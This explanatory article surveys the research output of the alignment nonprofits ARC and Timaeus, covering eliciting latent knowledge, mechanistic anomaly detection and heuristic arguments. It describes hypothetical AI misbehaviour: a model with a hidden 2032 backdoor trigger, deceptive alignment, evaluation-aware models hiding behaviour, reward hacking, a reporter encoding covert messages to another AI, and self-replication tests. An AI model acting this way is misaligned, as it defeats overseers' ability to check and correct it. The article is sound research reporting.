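# What small theory-focused alignment nonprofits have produced: the records of ARC and Timaeus

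## What ARC and Timaeus are and what a theory group can produce

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) and Timaeus are two small nonprofits that research AI safety, mainly through mathematics. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, founded ARC in 2021. Timaeus followed in 2023 and built on the work of Daniel Murfet, a mathematician then at the University of Melbourne. ARC's researchers want to explain a trained network's behaviour from the numbers inside it, and to use that explanation to predict how the network will behave in new conditions. Researchers at Timaeus study how a network's internal structure forms during training, using tools from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe founded.

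ARC and Timaeus produce definitions, theorems, algorithms and experiments on mostly small networks. Neither builds the large commercial models whose safety is at issue. Timaeus relies more on experiments than ARC does. In its first progress update, in early 2024, it described its main research programme as primarily empirical up to that point.

### Training and alignment

A neural network is a long calculation that turns numbers representing a text or an image into other numbers, using layers of multiplication and addition with simple nonlinear steps in between. A language model outputs a probability for each possible next word. The calculation depends on the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that multiply the inputs at each layer. A large model has billions or trillions of them.

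Training is the search for good weights. The developer chooses a loss, which is a number that is high when the output is bad. For a language model the usual loss on one word is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next, so a confident right guess costs almost nothing and a confident wrong guess costs a lot. The loss of the whole network is the average over the n training examples:

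L(w) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here w stands for the weights, f_w(xᵢ) for the network's output on example i, yᵢ for the right answer and ℓ for the loss on a single example. Gradient descent lowers L in small steps. At each step the computer works out the gradient ∇L(w), a list of slopes that gives the change in L for a slight increase in each weight, and then moves every weight a little way downhill:

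w ← w − η∇L(w)

The step size η is small, and in practice the computer estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples each time. Developers of language models usually add a further stage, reinforcement learning, in which they score the model's behaviour and adjust the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano calls a current model "a giant black box of incomprehensible arithmetic". He can measure how often it solves a maths problem by running it, but he can't predict that rate by analysing how it works.

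Alignment is the effort to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. The Alignment Research Center describes its aim as "intent alignment", training models to be helpful and honest when they might otherwise be trying to manipulate or deceive people. A low loss or a high score doesn't show that a model is aligned, because a model can earn either for more than one reason. Christiano worries that when developers penalise bad behaviour in training, a model may learn to avoid the behaviour, or it may learn to avoid only the penalty, for instance by hiding what it does. Both models look the same as long as the developers can check their work.

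### Why some researchers want more than tests

In a 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton, who leads research at ARC alongside Christiano, gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Every test on ordinary inputs before then finds no problem, because the condition never holds. In 2032 it holds on every input, so the chance of failure goes from almost nothing to near certainty, although the weights have not changed. Researchers call such a change in the inputs a distribution shift.

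A tester who thinks of a date trigger can set the clock forward, but triggers that nobody has thought of are harder to test for. A model trying to pass its tests would do best to wait for a cue that testers can't easily fake. Christiano believes that current systems already know when somebody is evaluating them. If so, a model that merely wanted wide deployment would look aligned in every evaluation.

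Rare failures are a problem even when a model gets the same kinds of inputs in deployment as in testing. Suppose a model does something disastrous on one input in a billion. A developer who tests a million random inputs will see no failure with probability (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000, or about 99.9%. More generally, n clean tests show only that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n, at 95% confidence, so a million clean tests are still consistent with a rate of nearly three failures per million. A service that handles a billion queries a day would hit the one-in-a-billion failure about once a day. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), a conference paper from outside ARC, starts from the same problem.

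Training by itself does little to prevent rare failures, because the loss is an average, and an input that appears once in a billion examples adds only a billionth of its own loss to that average. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) argues that training for good average performance can leave the probability of rare, very harmful events uncontrolled. The common remedy is adversarial training, in which people or programs search for inputs that make the model misbehave and developers train on what they find. This can only remove failures that the search finds. ARC singles out deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training as a means to other ends, as a particularly dangerous case where the search might fail.

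Hilton's example is hypothetical, and how much weight to give it is a matter of judgement. Christiano guesses that there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, so he thinks they probably won't. He has interests on both sides of the question. He runs ARC, and Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported in September that he was joining the boards of OpenAI and its nonprofit.

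In this debate, "guarantee" has several meanings, most of them well short of a proof that a given model is safe. In the near term, ARC hopes to estimate from a model's weights how often it would fail, without having to observe a failure. Resolution, a nonprofit that leaders of Timaeus helped start in 2026, aims for asymptotic guarantees, which are theorems that a training procedure reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level if quantities such as training time and data are large enough. Such theorems exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution's founders plan to prove theorems under simplifying assumptions about training and then bring actual practice as close to those assumptions as they can, rather than prove a theorem for neural networks.

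### Dates, and the split between ARC and METR

For most of its first three years ARC housed two quite different projects, which makes the order of events important.

- **April 2021.** Christiano announces ARC in *Announcing the Alignment Research Center* (2021), three months after leaving OpenAI. He is its only researcher.
- **March 2023.** ARC's evaluations team, ARC Evals, publishes an update on its tests of GPT-4 and Claude, the models of OpenAI and Anthropic.
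- **September 2023.** ARC Evals announces that it will leave ARC.
- **October 2023.** Timaeus launches.
- **December 2023.** ARC Evals takes the name METR and becomes a nonprofit of its own.
- **June 2026.** Timaeus's leaders and researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute found Resolution, at first under the name Sequent.
- **August 2026.** Christiano returns to ARC as executive director.

ARC Evals did behavioural testing, not theory. Its staff wanted to find out whether a language model could keep itself running on a cloud server, get money and computing power, and copy itself. They gave the model the means to run code on a remote server and control a browser, set it a task such as installing an open-source language model on that server, and watched how far it got. If a step could do harm in the real world, they simulated the result. For example, when the model wrote an email to a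 stranger, a researcher received it and replied in the stranger's place. ARC's theorists were trying to get past the limits of this kind of evidence.

Beth Barnes ran the evaluations project, ARC Evals, with Christiano and Holden Karnofsky as advisers. ARC Evals described itself as "largely siloed from ARC's other work". *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, a recruitment notice, lists Christiano as the leader of the separate theory team, with Mark Xu and Jacob Hilton as its other permanent members.

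So a 2023 account that credits ARC with testing GPT-4 is about the evaluations team that became METR. That team also wrote the essay on Responsible Scaling Policies, the commitments by which AI companies tie their safeguards to their models' dangerous abilities, and published it a week after the split was announced. METR has since evaluated many more models, up to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Any influence this work has had on companies and governments belongs to METR's record. ARC can take credit for incubating the project, and Christiano for advising it. He also sat on METR's board for a time, though METR now lists him as no longer affiliated.

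### Seven kinds of output

Apart from the evaluations, a theory group's record is less visible. It consists of sharper problem statements, definitions, theorems, algorithms that beat a baseline, experiments, published accounts of obstacles, and use of its work by other people. The standard for success differs a good deal among these.

A sharper problem statement turns a worry into a question whose answer people can check. The worry about the 2032 model takes this form in Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). Given a model and a formally specified distribution of inputs, how can one estimate the probability that the output has some yes-or-no property, even when the property is too rare for random sampling to find? Two people who disagree about the dangers of AI could still agree on whether a proposed method answers this question. By that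 standard ARC's output is mixed, as ARC more or less concedes in its recruitment notice. Some of its problems are purely mathematical, including a set on matrix completion (filling in the missing entries of a table of numbers) that is well-posed enough to carry prizes. Much of the rest falls between formal problems and informal questions.

Definitions can't be true or false, so they have to be judged indirectly, by whether they cover the cases people had in mind, exclude others, and let someone prove something. ARC's paper *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, which ARC describes as a study of "a formal notion of backdoors", attempts such a definition. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, and the 2032 model would have one. Resolution's founders suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. If so, a definition deserves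 real credit, but only once theorems or algorithms use it.

Other mathematicians, or a proof-checking program, can check a theorem's proof line by line, but no proof can show that the theorem's assumptions hold for real networks. Resolution's founders write that their theories will be simplified, and that an experiment could add confidence even to a formal proof. The original theorems behind Timaeus's work are Watanabe's, and the theory was mathematically established before Timaeus existed. Timaeus set out to learn whether anyone could estimate the theory's central quantities at a useful scale, and whether its predictions held for realistic models, especially language models.

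ARC's estimation algorithms need to be compared with a rival method, which in this case is random sampling: running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. A fair comparison gives both methods the same computing budget and fixes the measure of error in advance, and it is more convincing when outsiders do the measuring. ARC has gone some way towards this by setting up the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge with AIcrowd, which runs the contest. Anyone can try to improve on ARC's algorithms for random multilayer perceptrons, which are plain layered networks with random, untrained weights. A win there doesn't show how well the method would work on a trained network.

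An experiment is most informative when its results could contradict what the researchers expected. Timaeus began with the idea that structure in networks forms in phase transitions, abrupt changes like the freezing of water. Its experiments on a language model with 3 million weights did find distinct stages in training, including some that had not been visible before, but the stages were not necessarily fast when counted in training steps. Timaeus now uses the term "developmental stages" instead, which suggests that the experiments did test its idea. Results also count for more when they come from larger models and when other groups repeat them, and 3 million weights is a tiny fraction of what a commercial model has. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) came to experiments late, and called Wu and Hilton's October 2024 paper its "first empirical paper".

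Much of what theorists learn is that something won't work. ARC's researchers give up on an algorithm as soon as they can tell a plausible story of how it would eventually fail, so they can discard most ideas on paper without building them. ARC acknowledges that this method may miss strategies that work only because real networks have some helpful structure. An obstacle counts as an output if someone publishes it in a form that others can check, such as a specific counterexample, and it rules out an approach that people were pursuing. ARC has pointed readers to a sequence of posts in which David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, examines several obstacles to its programme. His criticism is useful because few outsiders know the work well enough to find its weak points.

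Use by others is the hardest of the seven to show. By early 2024 members of Timaeus had given talks at DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI and had released devinterp, a software package for their techniques. This made the work available, but uptake would mean that an outside researcher got a result with the package, or that a developer trained or monitored a model differently because of it. Christiano set a demanding target in 2021, when he saw a good chance that theory would bring big improvements in alignment "within the next few years" and a good chance that leading laboratories would put them into practice. Resolution's founders wrote in 2026 that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet managed to affect how deep learning works at the frontier. They had a reason to stress the gap, since they were arguing for a new and much larger organisation, but four of the seven founding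 team members came from Timaeus, one of the nonprofits in question.

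## Eliciting latent knowledge, ARC's first research problem

ARC published its first research problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), in December 2021, eight months after Christiano announced the organisation. Latent knowledge is information that a network's internal calculations contain but that its normal output may not reveal. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how developers could train a model to report what it internally represents as true when people can't check the answer themselves.

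### The diamond in the vault

An AI system guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and moving equipment. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but can't work the equipment well enough to stop a clever thief. The system does this in three parts:

- A predictor takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that the camera would record if the system took those actions.
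- A rating model estimates how good a person would judge that footage to be.
- A search procedure goes through many sequences of actions and picks one whose predicted footage gets a good rating.

People rate the footage without seeing the room. One sequence of actions might keep the thief out, while another might let the thief put up a screen that shows the camera a picture of the diamond. Both produce footage of a safe diamond, so both get a good rating. The owner could add more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on people staying ahead of a system searching for plans that fool them.

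ARC starts from the predictor's correct forecast of the footage. If that forecast depends on the screen, for example because the screen later tears, then the predictor's internal calculations must represent the screen somehow. So ARC adds a "reporter", an extra output stage that reads the predictor's internal numbers and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" With an honest reporter, the owner could reject any plan that gets the answer "no", without understanding how the tampering worked.

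### Why the training data can't separate two reporters

The obvious way to train a reporter is on easy cases. The developers let a weak AI run the vault, so that people can follow everything it does and spot any tampering. People label these cases, the reporter learns from the labels, and the developers hope the reporter will also answer honestly in cases that people can't follow.

To test this idea, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow from A to B means B depends on A. Someone who knows the values of a few variables can use the net to calculate probabilities for the rest. The two nets can have very different variables. The predictor's might record what is at each point in space, while the human's has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as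 "in the vault" and "in the thief's bag".

Training could produce two different reporters. The "direct translator" finds the diamond's position in the predictor's variables and converts it into the human's terms. The "human simulator" uses only the footage and the actions to predict what a person who saw them would conclude.

Let z stand for the predictor's internal state, v for the footage and actions, and q for a question. The translator's answer is T(z, q) and the simulator's is H(v, q). People produce the labels by looking at v, so the label on every training example is H(v, q) by construction. In the easy cases people are right, which means that T(z, q) = H(v, q) on every example, and the two reporters have the same loss:

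L(T) = L(H)

More easy examples don't help, because each one adds the same amount to L(H) and L(T). If a person mislabels even one example, the simulator copies the mistake, the translator doesn't, and L(H) falls below L(T). The two reporters disagree only in cases like the one with the screen, where the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". The developers have no reliable labels for those cases.

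This doesn't show that training would produce the simulator. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that translation is the most natural way for a network to answer, but they argue that nobody has a reason to be sure of it.

### The game of builder and breaker

ARC's researchers work on such questions by playing a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a possible world, including how the predictor works inside, and a bad reporter that would do at least as well in training as the honest one. The builder can argue that the breaker's story is inconsistent or that training would still favour honesty. If that fails, the builder needs a new strategy.

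The breaker has to describe a clear failure, in which the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer, and "knows" that the answer is wrong. For example, the model might correctly predict the effects of a theft while denying that the theft took place. The breaker doesn't have to show that the failure is likely. Christiano and colleagues set this strict standard because AI might improve quickly. A method that works on human-level systems could soon fail on more capable ones, with little warning and little time to find another.

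Real networks aren't tidy Bayes nets, and Christiano and colleagues discuss this objection. They answer that a sound method shouldn't fail just because a predictor is tidy, and that a messier predictor would probably make honesty harder to train. This is a reasonable way to find weak points, but it gives less reason to think that a defeated strategy would fail in practice.

The rules also require that a solution use only a little more computing power than training the same model without a reporter. The report does not formally define what a model "knows". Christiano and colleagues offer informal criteria and argue that the failures found so far are too blatant for the definition to matter.

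### Two proposals that fail

One proposal is to get labels from someone who knows more than the observers. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the observers, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the label wrong, while the translator gets it right.

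The breaker replies with a reporter that still reasons in human concepts, but more thoroughly than any observer. It checks all hundred weaknesses and finds number 9. It makes a mistake only when the predictor has missed the tampering, and then the translator is wrong too, so the two reporters again have the same loss. After training, the vault's AI corrupts the camera's memory using a fact about transistors that no human knows. The thorough reporter has no concept for this and reports that the diamond is safe. Christiano and colleagues then consider AI assistants that teach people new science, but doing enough science might take far more computing power than training the predictor did.

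Better labels alone didn't seem to be enough, so another group of proposals changes what training rewards. The developers add a penalty that depends on how the reporter works inside:

total loss = L(R) + λ · penalty(R)

Here R is the reporter and λ sets how much the penalty counts. If two reporters have the same L, the penalty determines which one is preferred. One version penalises reporters that rely on the late stages of the predictor's calculation. The predictor works out events before the final footage. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor works out that the thief takes the diamond, but the simulator has to wait for the finished footage, because a clue such as the tearing screen might appear in it. The penalty therefore counts all the computation that went into the numbers the reporter reads. It also counts the reporter's own computation, to stop it from redoing the predictor's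 work.

In the counterexample, a careful thief first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and he steals the diamond only if he can do so unnoticed. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor has not yet worked out whether he will steal the diamond, but it is already clear that no one will notice anything. A reporter could stop as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is. This reporter would finish earlier than the translator, incur a smaller penalty, and answer that the diamond is safe. If the shortcut ever saves time on the training data, training can favour it.

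Some penalties came closer to working. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that a penalty on the reporter's computing time, combined with cleverly chosen hard questions, would favour the translator, and they left the question for further research.

### The prize contest

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* invited the public to take the builder's role, offering between $5,000 and $50,000 for a strategy. An entry didn't have to solve ELK, but it had to survive the counterexamples ARC had already described. ARC listed nine features of a hard case, including a predictor of unlimited size and tampering that leaves no later trace. It also wanted the contest to help people learn the problem well enough to contribute.

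ARC judged the early entries in a separate first round. According to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, 25 people submitted 30 proposals in that round, and eight of them shared $70,000. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals by the end of the contest and awarded $274,000, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. ARC had also reserved $50,000 for an unfamiliar proposal that was especially promising or took a new idea to break, but nobody won it.

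The most popular winning idea was to reward a reporter whose answers help another AI, for instance by letting it reconstruct the predictor's internal state. A reporter that only repeats what a person would believe should be little help, because its answers leave out the hidden events. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that encodes a message to the other AI in its answers. If the footage shows nothing about the dark side of the moon, for example, the reporter can make up answers about it that carry the message. ARC acknowledged that this counterexample requires an extra pessimistic assumption, and it gave prizes to proposals that only this kind of counterexample could defeat.

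ARC did not present any entry as a solution. It grouped about 90% of the submissions into families and gave at least one counterexample for each family. Some of the counterexamples were tentative. For example, proposals in one family would compress the predictor's state until the reporter could no longer tell what people would see, and ARC wasn't sure that its counterexample was computationally possible. ARC set the problem, found the counterexamples and judged the entries itself, and it admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls".

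ARC was surprised by the number and quality of the entries, but it had already considered most of the approaches. The contest may have been more useful for finding people than ideas. Hilton, now one of ARC's research leaders, was among the winners. Other winners, including Barnes and Karnofsky, were already close to ARC; the ELK report thanks Karnofsky for his comments.

### What other researchers took from ELK

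Work on ELK soon began outside ARC. EleutherAI, an open research group, set up a project under the same name, and EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* credits Christiano and ARC with identifying the problem.

Other researchers built a laboratory version of the vault, called measurement tampering detection. A model predicts several measurements of one outcome. A small trusted set of examples contains no tampering. In the rest, all the measurements may be positive because the outcome happened or because something faked them. If the measurements contradict each other, there was tampering. The researchers train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, on the trusted and contradictory examples, then test whether it can detect cases in which every measurement was faked, which it sometimes can. The method requires clumsy tampering to look like successful tampering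 inside the model. ARC's list of hard features for the contest included a case where the two have nothing in common that people could recognise.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) also tested probes, using language models trained to give systematically wrong answers in certain contexts. The probes could usually read the right answer from the models' internal activity even when the models gave the wrong one. This is encouraging for models that use concepts people share. It is little evidence about ARC's hardest case, a model that uses concepts people lack, because the researchers could only score the probes on questions whose answers they knew.

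### Mechanistic anomaly detection

ARC moved to a different approach in late 2022. Christiano's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* described joint work with Mark Xu on mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), which flags outputs that look normal but have an unusual internal cause. In the vault example, the developers would collect cases in which they trust that the diamond stayed safe, and find an explanation of why the predictor's footage shows the diamond in those cases. For a new plan, they would check whether the same explanation still accounts for the footage. If the diamond appears because of a screen, the explanation fails and the system raises an alarm. No one would have to understand the explanation or translate the predictor's concepts into human ones.

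The plan depends on a mathematical account of what an explanation is, which ARC looked for in heuristic arguments, and on being able to tell two mechanisms apart. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives reasons to think that some pairs of mechanisms could be different yet impossible to distinguish with a feasible amount of computation. That would be a serious problem for MAD and many other approaches to alignment, though ARC listed four ways one might still detect tampering. David Matolcsi has since raised his own objections to MAD.

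The idea has had some testing outside ARC. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston et al. (2025) trained a large variety of detectors to flag test cases that differed substantially from the training cases. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. Johnston et al. concluded that such methods may be good enough where little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and ways of evaluating them. They tested anomaly detection in general because ARC had no finished explanation-based method to try.

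ARC still has none. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by Mike Winer, a physicist who works with ARC, gives the fullest recent account. Winer lists MAD as an optional part of ARC's plan. He thinks that if it worked, it would cure both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. But nobody has stated this as a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Winer can't say how MAD would work, doubts that anyone else at ARC can, and describes it as "mostly on the back burner". He is speaking for himself, and says many of his colleagues remain optimistic.

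Christiano and colleagues had hoped that by the end of 2022 they would be well on the way to a solution or to a clear sense of why the problem is hard. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. Nearly five years later, ARC has neither a solution nor a counterexample showing the problem is impossible. It has a problem statement that other groups have built experiments on, and a published list of strategies with the ways each could fail. A physicist who visited ARC for two weeks wrote in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* that ELK made sense as philosophy but was hard to turn into experiments on current models. By then ARC had moved on to questions about estimating what a network does, which are much easier to state precisely.

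## Heuristic arguments, from the 2022 paper to low-probability estimation

Heuristic arguments are the rough probabilistic reasoning that mathematicians use to guess answers they can't prove, and ARC bases its attempt to define what counts as an explanation on them. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) set out the problem of making this reasoning formal.

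ARC was looking for something between two ways of analysing a network. Interpretability researchers try to explain what a model is doing, which may be impossible if the model doesn't work in a way people can understand. Formal verification gives complete certainty, but even simple facts about a small network may have no feasible proof. A computer could check a formal heuristic argument much as it checks a proof, but the conclusion would be a best guess, open to revision.

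### The presumption of independence

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many, but it is easy to estimate how many there should be. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. Calculating the chance that x and x + 2 are both prime is extremely hard. Mathematicians therefore treat the two events as independent until someone gives a reason not to:

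P(A and B) ≈ P(A) · P(B)

Christiano and colleagues use the term "presumption of independence" for the default assumption that two quantities are independent unless there is a known reason to think otherwise, and they credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating it in essentially the same form. For twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, it gives a probability of about 1/ln²N that N and N + 2 are both prime, and so about N/ln²N pairs up to N. For N = 1,000,000, ln N is about 13.8, so the probability is about 1 in 191 and the estimate is about 5,240 pairs.

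The true count is 8,169, so the estimate needs correcting. If x is a prime above 2, it is odd, so x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. A random number has a two-thirds chance of not being a multiple of 3, but if x is not a multiple of 3, that chance is only one-half for x + 2. This multiplies the estimate by (1/2)/(2/3), or 3/4. The factor for 5 is 15/16, and the factors for larger primes are closer to 1. Together they raise the estimate by about 32%, to roughly 6,900. Most of the remaining gap arises because 1/ln N is the chance of being prime only for numbers near a million, and smaller numbers are prime more often. Letting the chance vary with x gives about 8,250, which is 1% too high.

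An estimate like this can be wrong by chance. Between 10,000 and 10,100 the method predicts about one pair, but finding none or several would not be very surprising. It can also be wrong because someone has missed a connection. For pairs (x, x + 1), the same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes with probability 1, a figure that accounts for chance but not for the risk of missing something. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3.

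### How an estimate changes as arguments arrive

Christiano and colleagues work through a longer series of revisions for the equation a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴, where a, b and c are positive whole numbers. They first treat "is a sum of two fourth powers" and "is a fourth power" as independent.

| What someone points out | Estimated chance that a solution exists |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2.8% |
| There is no solution with a = 6 and b no larger than 6 | 2.3% |
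| Any solution whose terms share a factor is a scaled-up copy of a smaller one | 1.4% |
| Fourth powers, and sums of two of them, are both more common at the low end of the range | 1.7% |
| Every fourth power leaves remainder 0 or 1 when divided by 5 | 2.2% |

Some corrections raise the estimate and others lower it, and none is very large. Checking a modest number of further small cases lowers the estimate to about 0.01%, and there is actually no solution.

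The estimate for a³ + b³ = c³ needs a much bigger revision. The basic method gives a probability of 1 that a solution exists, but only about three expected solutions among numbers up to a million. A search finds none, which has a probability of about 5% under this method. An algebraic formula turns any solution into a much larger one, and analysis shows that every large solution must come from a smaller one through this formula. Since there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimate falls from 1 to 0. Mathematicians noticed the formula centuries before anyone proved Fermat's last theorem, which covers all exponents above 2.

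### What ARC wanted from an estimator

A proof checker takes a statement and a claimed proof, and accepts or rejects the proof. ARC wanted a similar program, a "heuristic estimator", that would take a mathematical expression and a set of arguments and return a best guess of the expression's value. The estimator would not look for arguments itself. Christiano and colleagues listed six properties it should have:

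- It gives a constant its own value.
- Its estimates add up, so the estimate of X + Y is the estimate of X plus the estimate of Y.
- If one of the arguments proves that X is at least 0, the estimate of X is never negative.
- Irrelevant arguments don't change the estimate.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments doesn't change it either.
- If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of XY is the estimate of X times the estimate of Y.

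They knew of no estimator that met all six requirements. Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), later examined an algorithm for logical circuits that meets the requirements about adding up and respecting proofs, but uninformative arguments can change the algorithm's answers.

ARC's test case was estimating how often a logical circuit, which combines bits through gates such as AND and OR, outputs 1 on random inputs. The simplest method treats the inputs to every gate as independent. In one small example, the circuit outputs 1 when exactly one of two AND gates does. The method estimates that each AND gate outputs 1 with probability 3/8, which gives 2 · (3/8) · (5/8) = 30/64 for the whole circuit. The true value is 16/64, because the two gates share an input and usually agree.

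Tracking correlations between gates would help, but tracking all of them is slow, and tracking only some can produce impossible results. Suppose five quantities each have variance 1, each neighbouring pair has covariance 0.9, and the method counts every other covariance as 0. The method then calculates the variance of y₁ − y₂ + y₃ − y₄ + y₅ as 5 − 7.2 = −2.2, but a variance can't be negative. Cumulant propagation, the most general method in the 2022 paper, has the same flaw when it leaves out some of the statistics.

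Random sampling avoids these problems, but ARC wanted an alternative for two reasons. It would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples to tell a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹², while a heuristic argument can sometimes do it quickly. Sampling also doesn't show why a circuit behaves as it does. Getting 1 on a thousand random inputs is strong evidence about a circuit's behaviour, but an unreadable, scrambled copy of the circuit would give the same evidence.

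Unlike a proof, a valid heuristic argument can make an estimate worse. If A, B and C are each +1 or −1, the starting estimate of A + B + C is 0. An argument correctly showing that A = 1 moves the estimate to 1, which is further from the true sum of −1 if B and C are both −1. Someone who chooses which arguments to present can therefore deliberately make the estimate less accurate.

### The no-coincidence principle

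This approach assumes that an argument usually exists. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes leave remainder 3 slightly more often than remainder 1 when divided by 4. Mathematicians now have a heuristic explanation, although it relies on an unproved generalisation of the Riemann hypothesis. Christiano and colleagues believed that mathematicians had adequately explained most of the patterns they had studied closely, but the paper had no formal definition of "explained" with which to test this.

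In 2023 the mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed a "no-coincidence principle", which holds that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* gives a version for circuits, in which a short deductive argument explains any surprising behaviour. Hilton has stressed that the reason does not have to be a proof.

ARC then turned the principle into a conjecture precise enough to prove or refute. It concerns random reversible circuits, which map 3n bits to 3n bits and never give the same output for two different inputs. A circuit has the surprising property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

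The presumption of independence gives an estimate of how rare P should be. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an output that also ends in n zeros, so a typical circuit should have about 2ⁿ such inputs. The chance of having none is roughly e^(−2ⁿ). For n = 10, these figures are about 1,024 and 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

The conjecture is that there is a fast program V that takes a circuit and a proposed explanation and meets two conditions. For every circuit with property P, some explanation makes V accept, while for 99% of random circuits, no explanation does. V may therefore accept some circuits without the property, and it doesn't have to use a formal proof system.

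Gay and colleagues proved in 2025 that the outputs of random reversible circuits are nearly independent, which supports the claim that P is rare. Nobody has proved or disproved that V exists. If V exists, that would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves structure an analyst could detect. If it doesn't, circuits that nobody can explain may be common, and AI models may well contain some.

In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) took a first step towards a version of the conjecture for neural networks. They studied very wide networks with random, untrained weights. With a natural choice of settings, such a network gives nearly independent outputs for different inputs exactly when its activation function (the nonlinear step between layers) averages to zero over a standard bell curve.

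ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, fails this test because its average is positive. Two inputs with correlation 0 have a correlation of about 0.32 after one layer and 0.49 after two, and the correlation approaches 1 as more layers are added. Subtracting 1/√(2π), about 0.4, from ReLU makes its average zero. A correlation of 0.5 then falls to about 0.43 after one layer and 0.36 after two, and continues towards 0.

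Dunbar and Aaronson suggest such networks as an alternative to reversible circuits, with a different rare property. A network has this property if no input from a chosen set gives an output whose numbers are all negative. They take no position on whether the conjecture is true. Their proof uses an approximation that ignores some effects of finite width, and for most activation functions the width has to grow exponentially with depth. The proof also doesn't cover trained networks, which are the ones that matter for safety.

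### Surprise accounting

ARC also needed a way to compare explanations. It is always possible to confirm a claim about a finite circuit by trying every input, but this explains nothing. In June 2024, the Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* set out a scoring rule:

total surprise = surprise in the explanation + surprise that remains after it

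An event with probability p has log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads has one bit. A good explanation has low total surprise.

In a small example, a circuit has eight yes/no inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. Its final gate was equally likely to be OR or AND. Each of the gate's two input wires could have started at any of 16 points in the circuit and had an even chance of including a NOT, which reverses its value.

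With no explanation, each output is like a coin flip, so 256 TRUEs carry 256 bits.

Specifying that the final gate is an OR then takes 1 bit. If the gate's two inputs were independent coin flips, each output would be TRUE with probability 3/4 and would still contribute log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. The 256 outputs would contribute about 106 bits, and the 1 bit for the gate brings the total to about 107.

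A better explanation adds that both wires start at the same point and exactly one has a NOT. The final gate therefore computes "s or not s", which is always true. The explanation uses 1 bit for the OR, 4 bits for the two wires starting at the same one of 16 points, and 1 bit for the single NOT. This leaves nothing unexplained, so the total is 6 bits. Checking all 256 cases would still take 256 bits, because each step of the check is another apparent coincidence.

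ARC's worked example uses a different circuit and ends with a 23-bit explanation. The number of bits depends on which circuits one assumes were possible. If the final gate could have been any of the 16 functions of two bits, specifying an OR would take 4 bits. ARC concedes that the choice of possible circuits is somewhat arbitrary, and it has not found a principled way to make it.

### An estimator that can't predict its own errors

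Surprise accounting compares explanations, but ARC still had no estimator that could use them. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) tried to narrow the search for one in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* by also requiring that an estimator not be able to predict its own errors.

Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no information about the digits, the estimate is 4.5 for each and 90 for the sum. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the digit for √102 is 4 lowers it to 90. After all twenty digits are proved, the estimate is the exact sum, 78.

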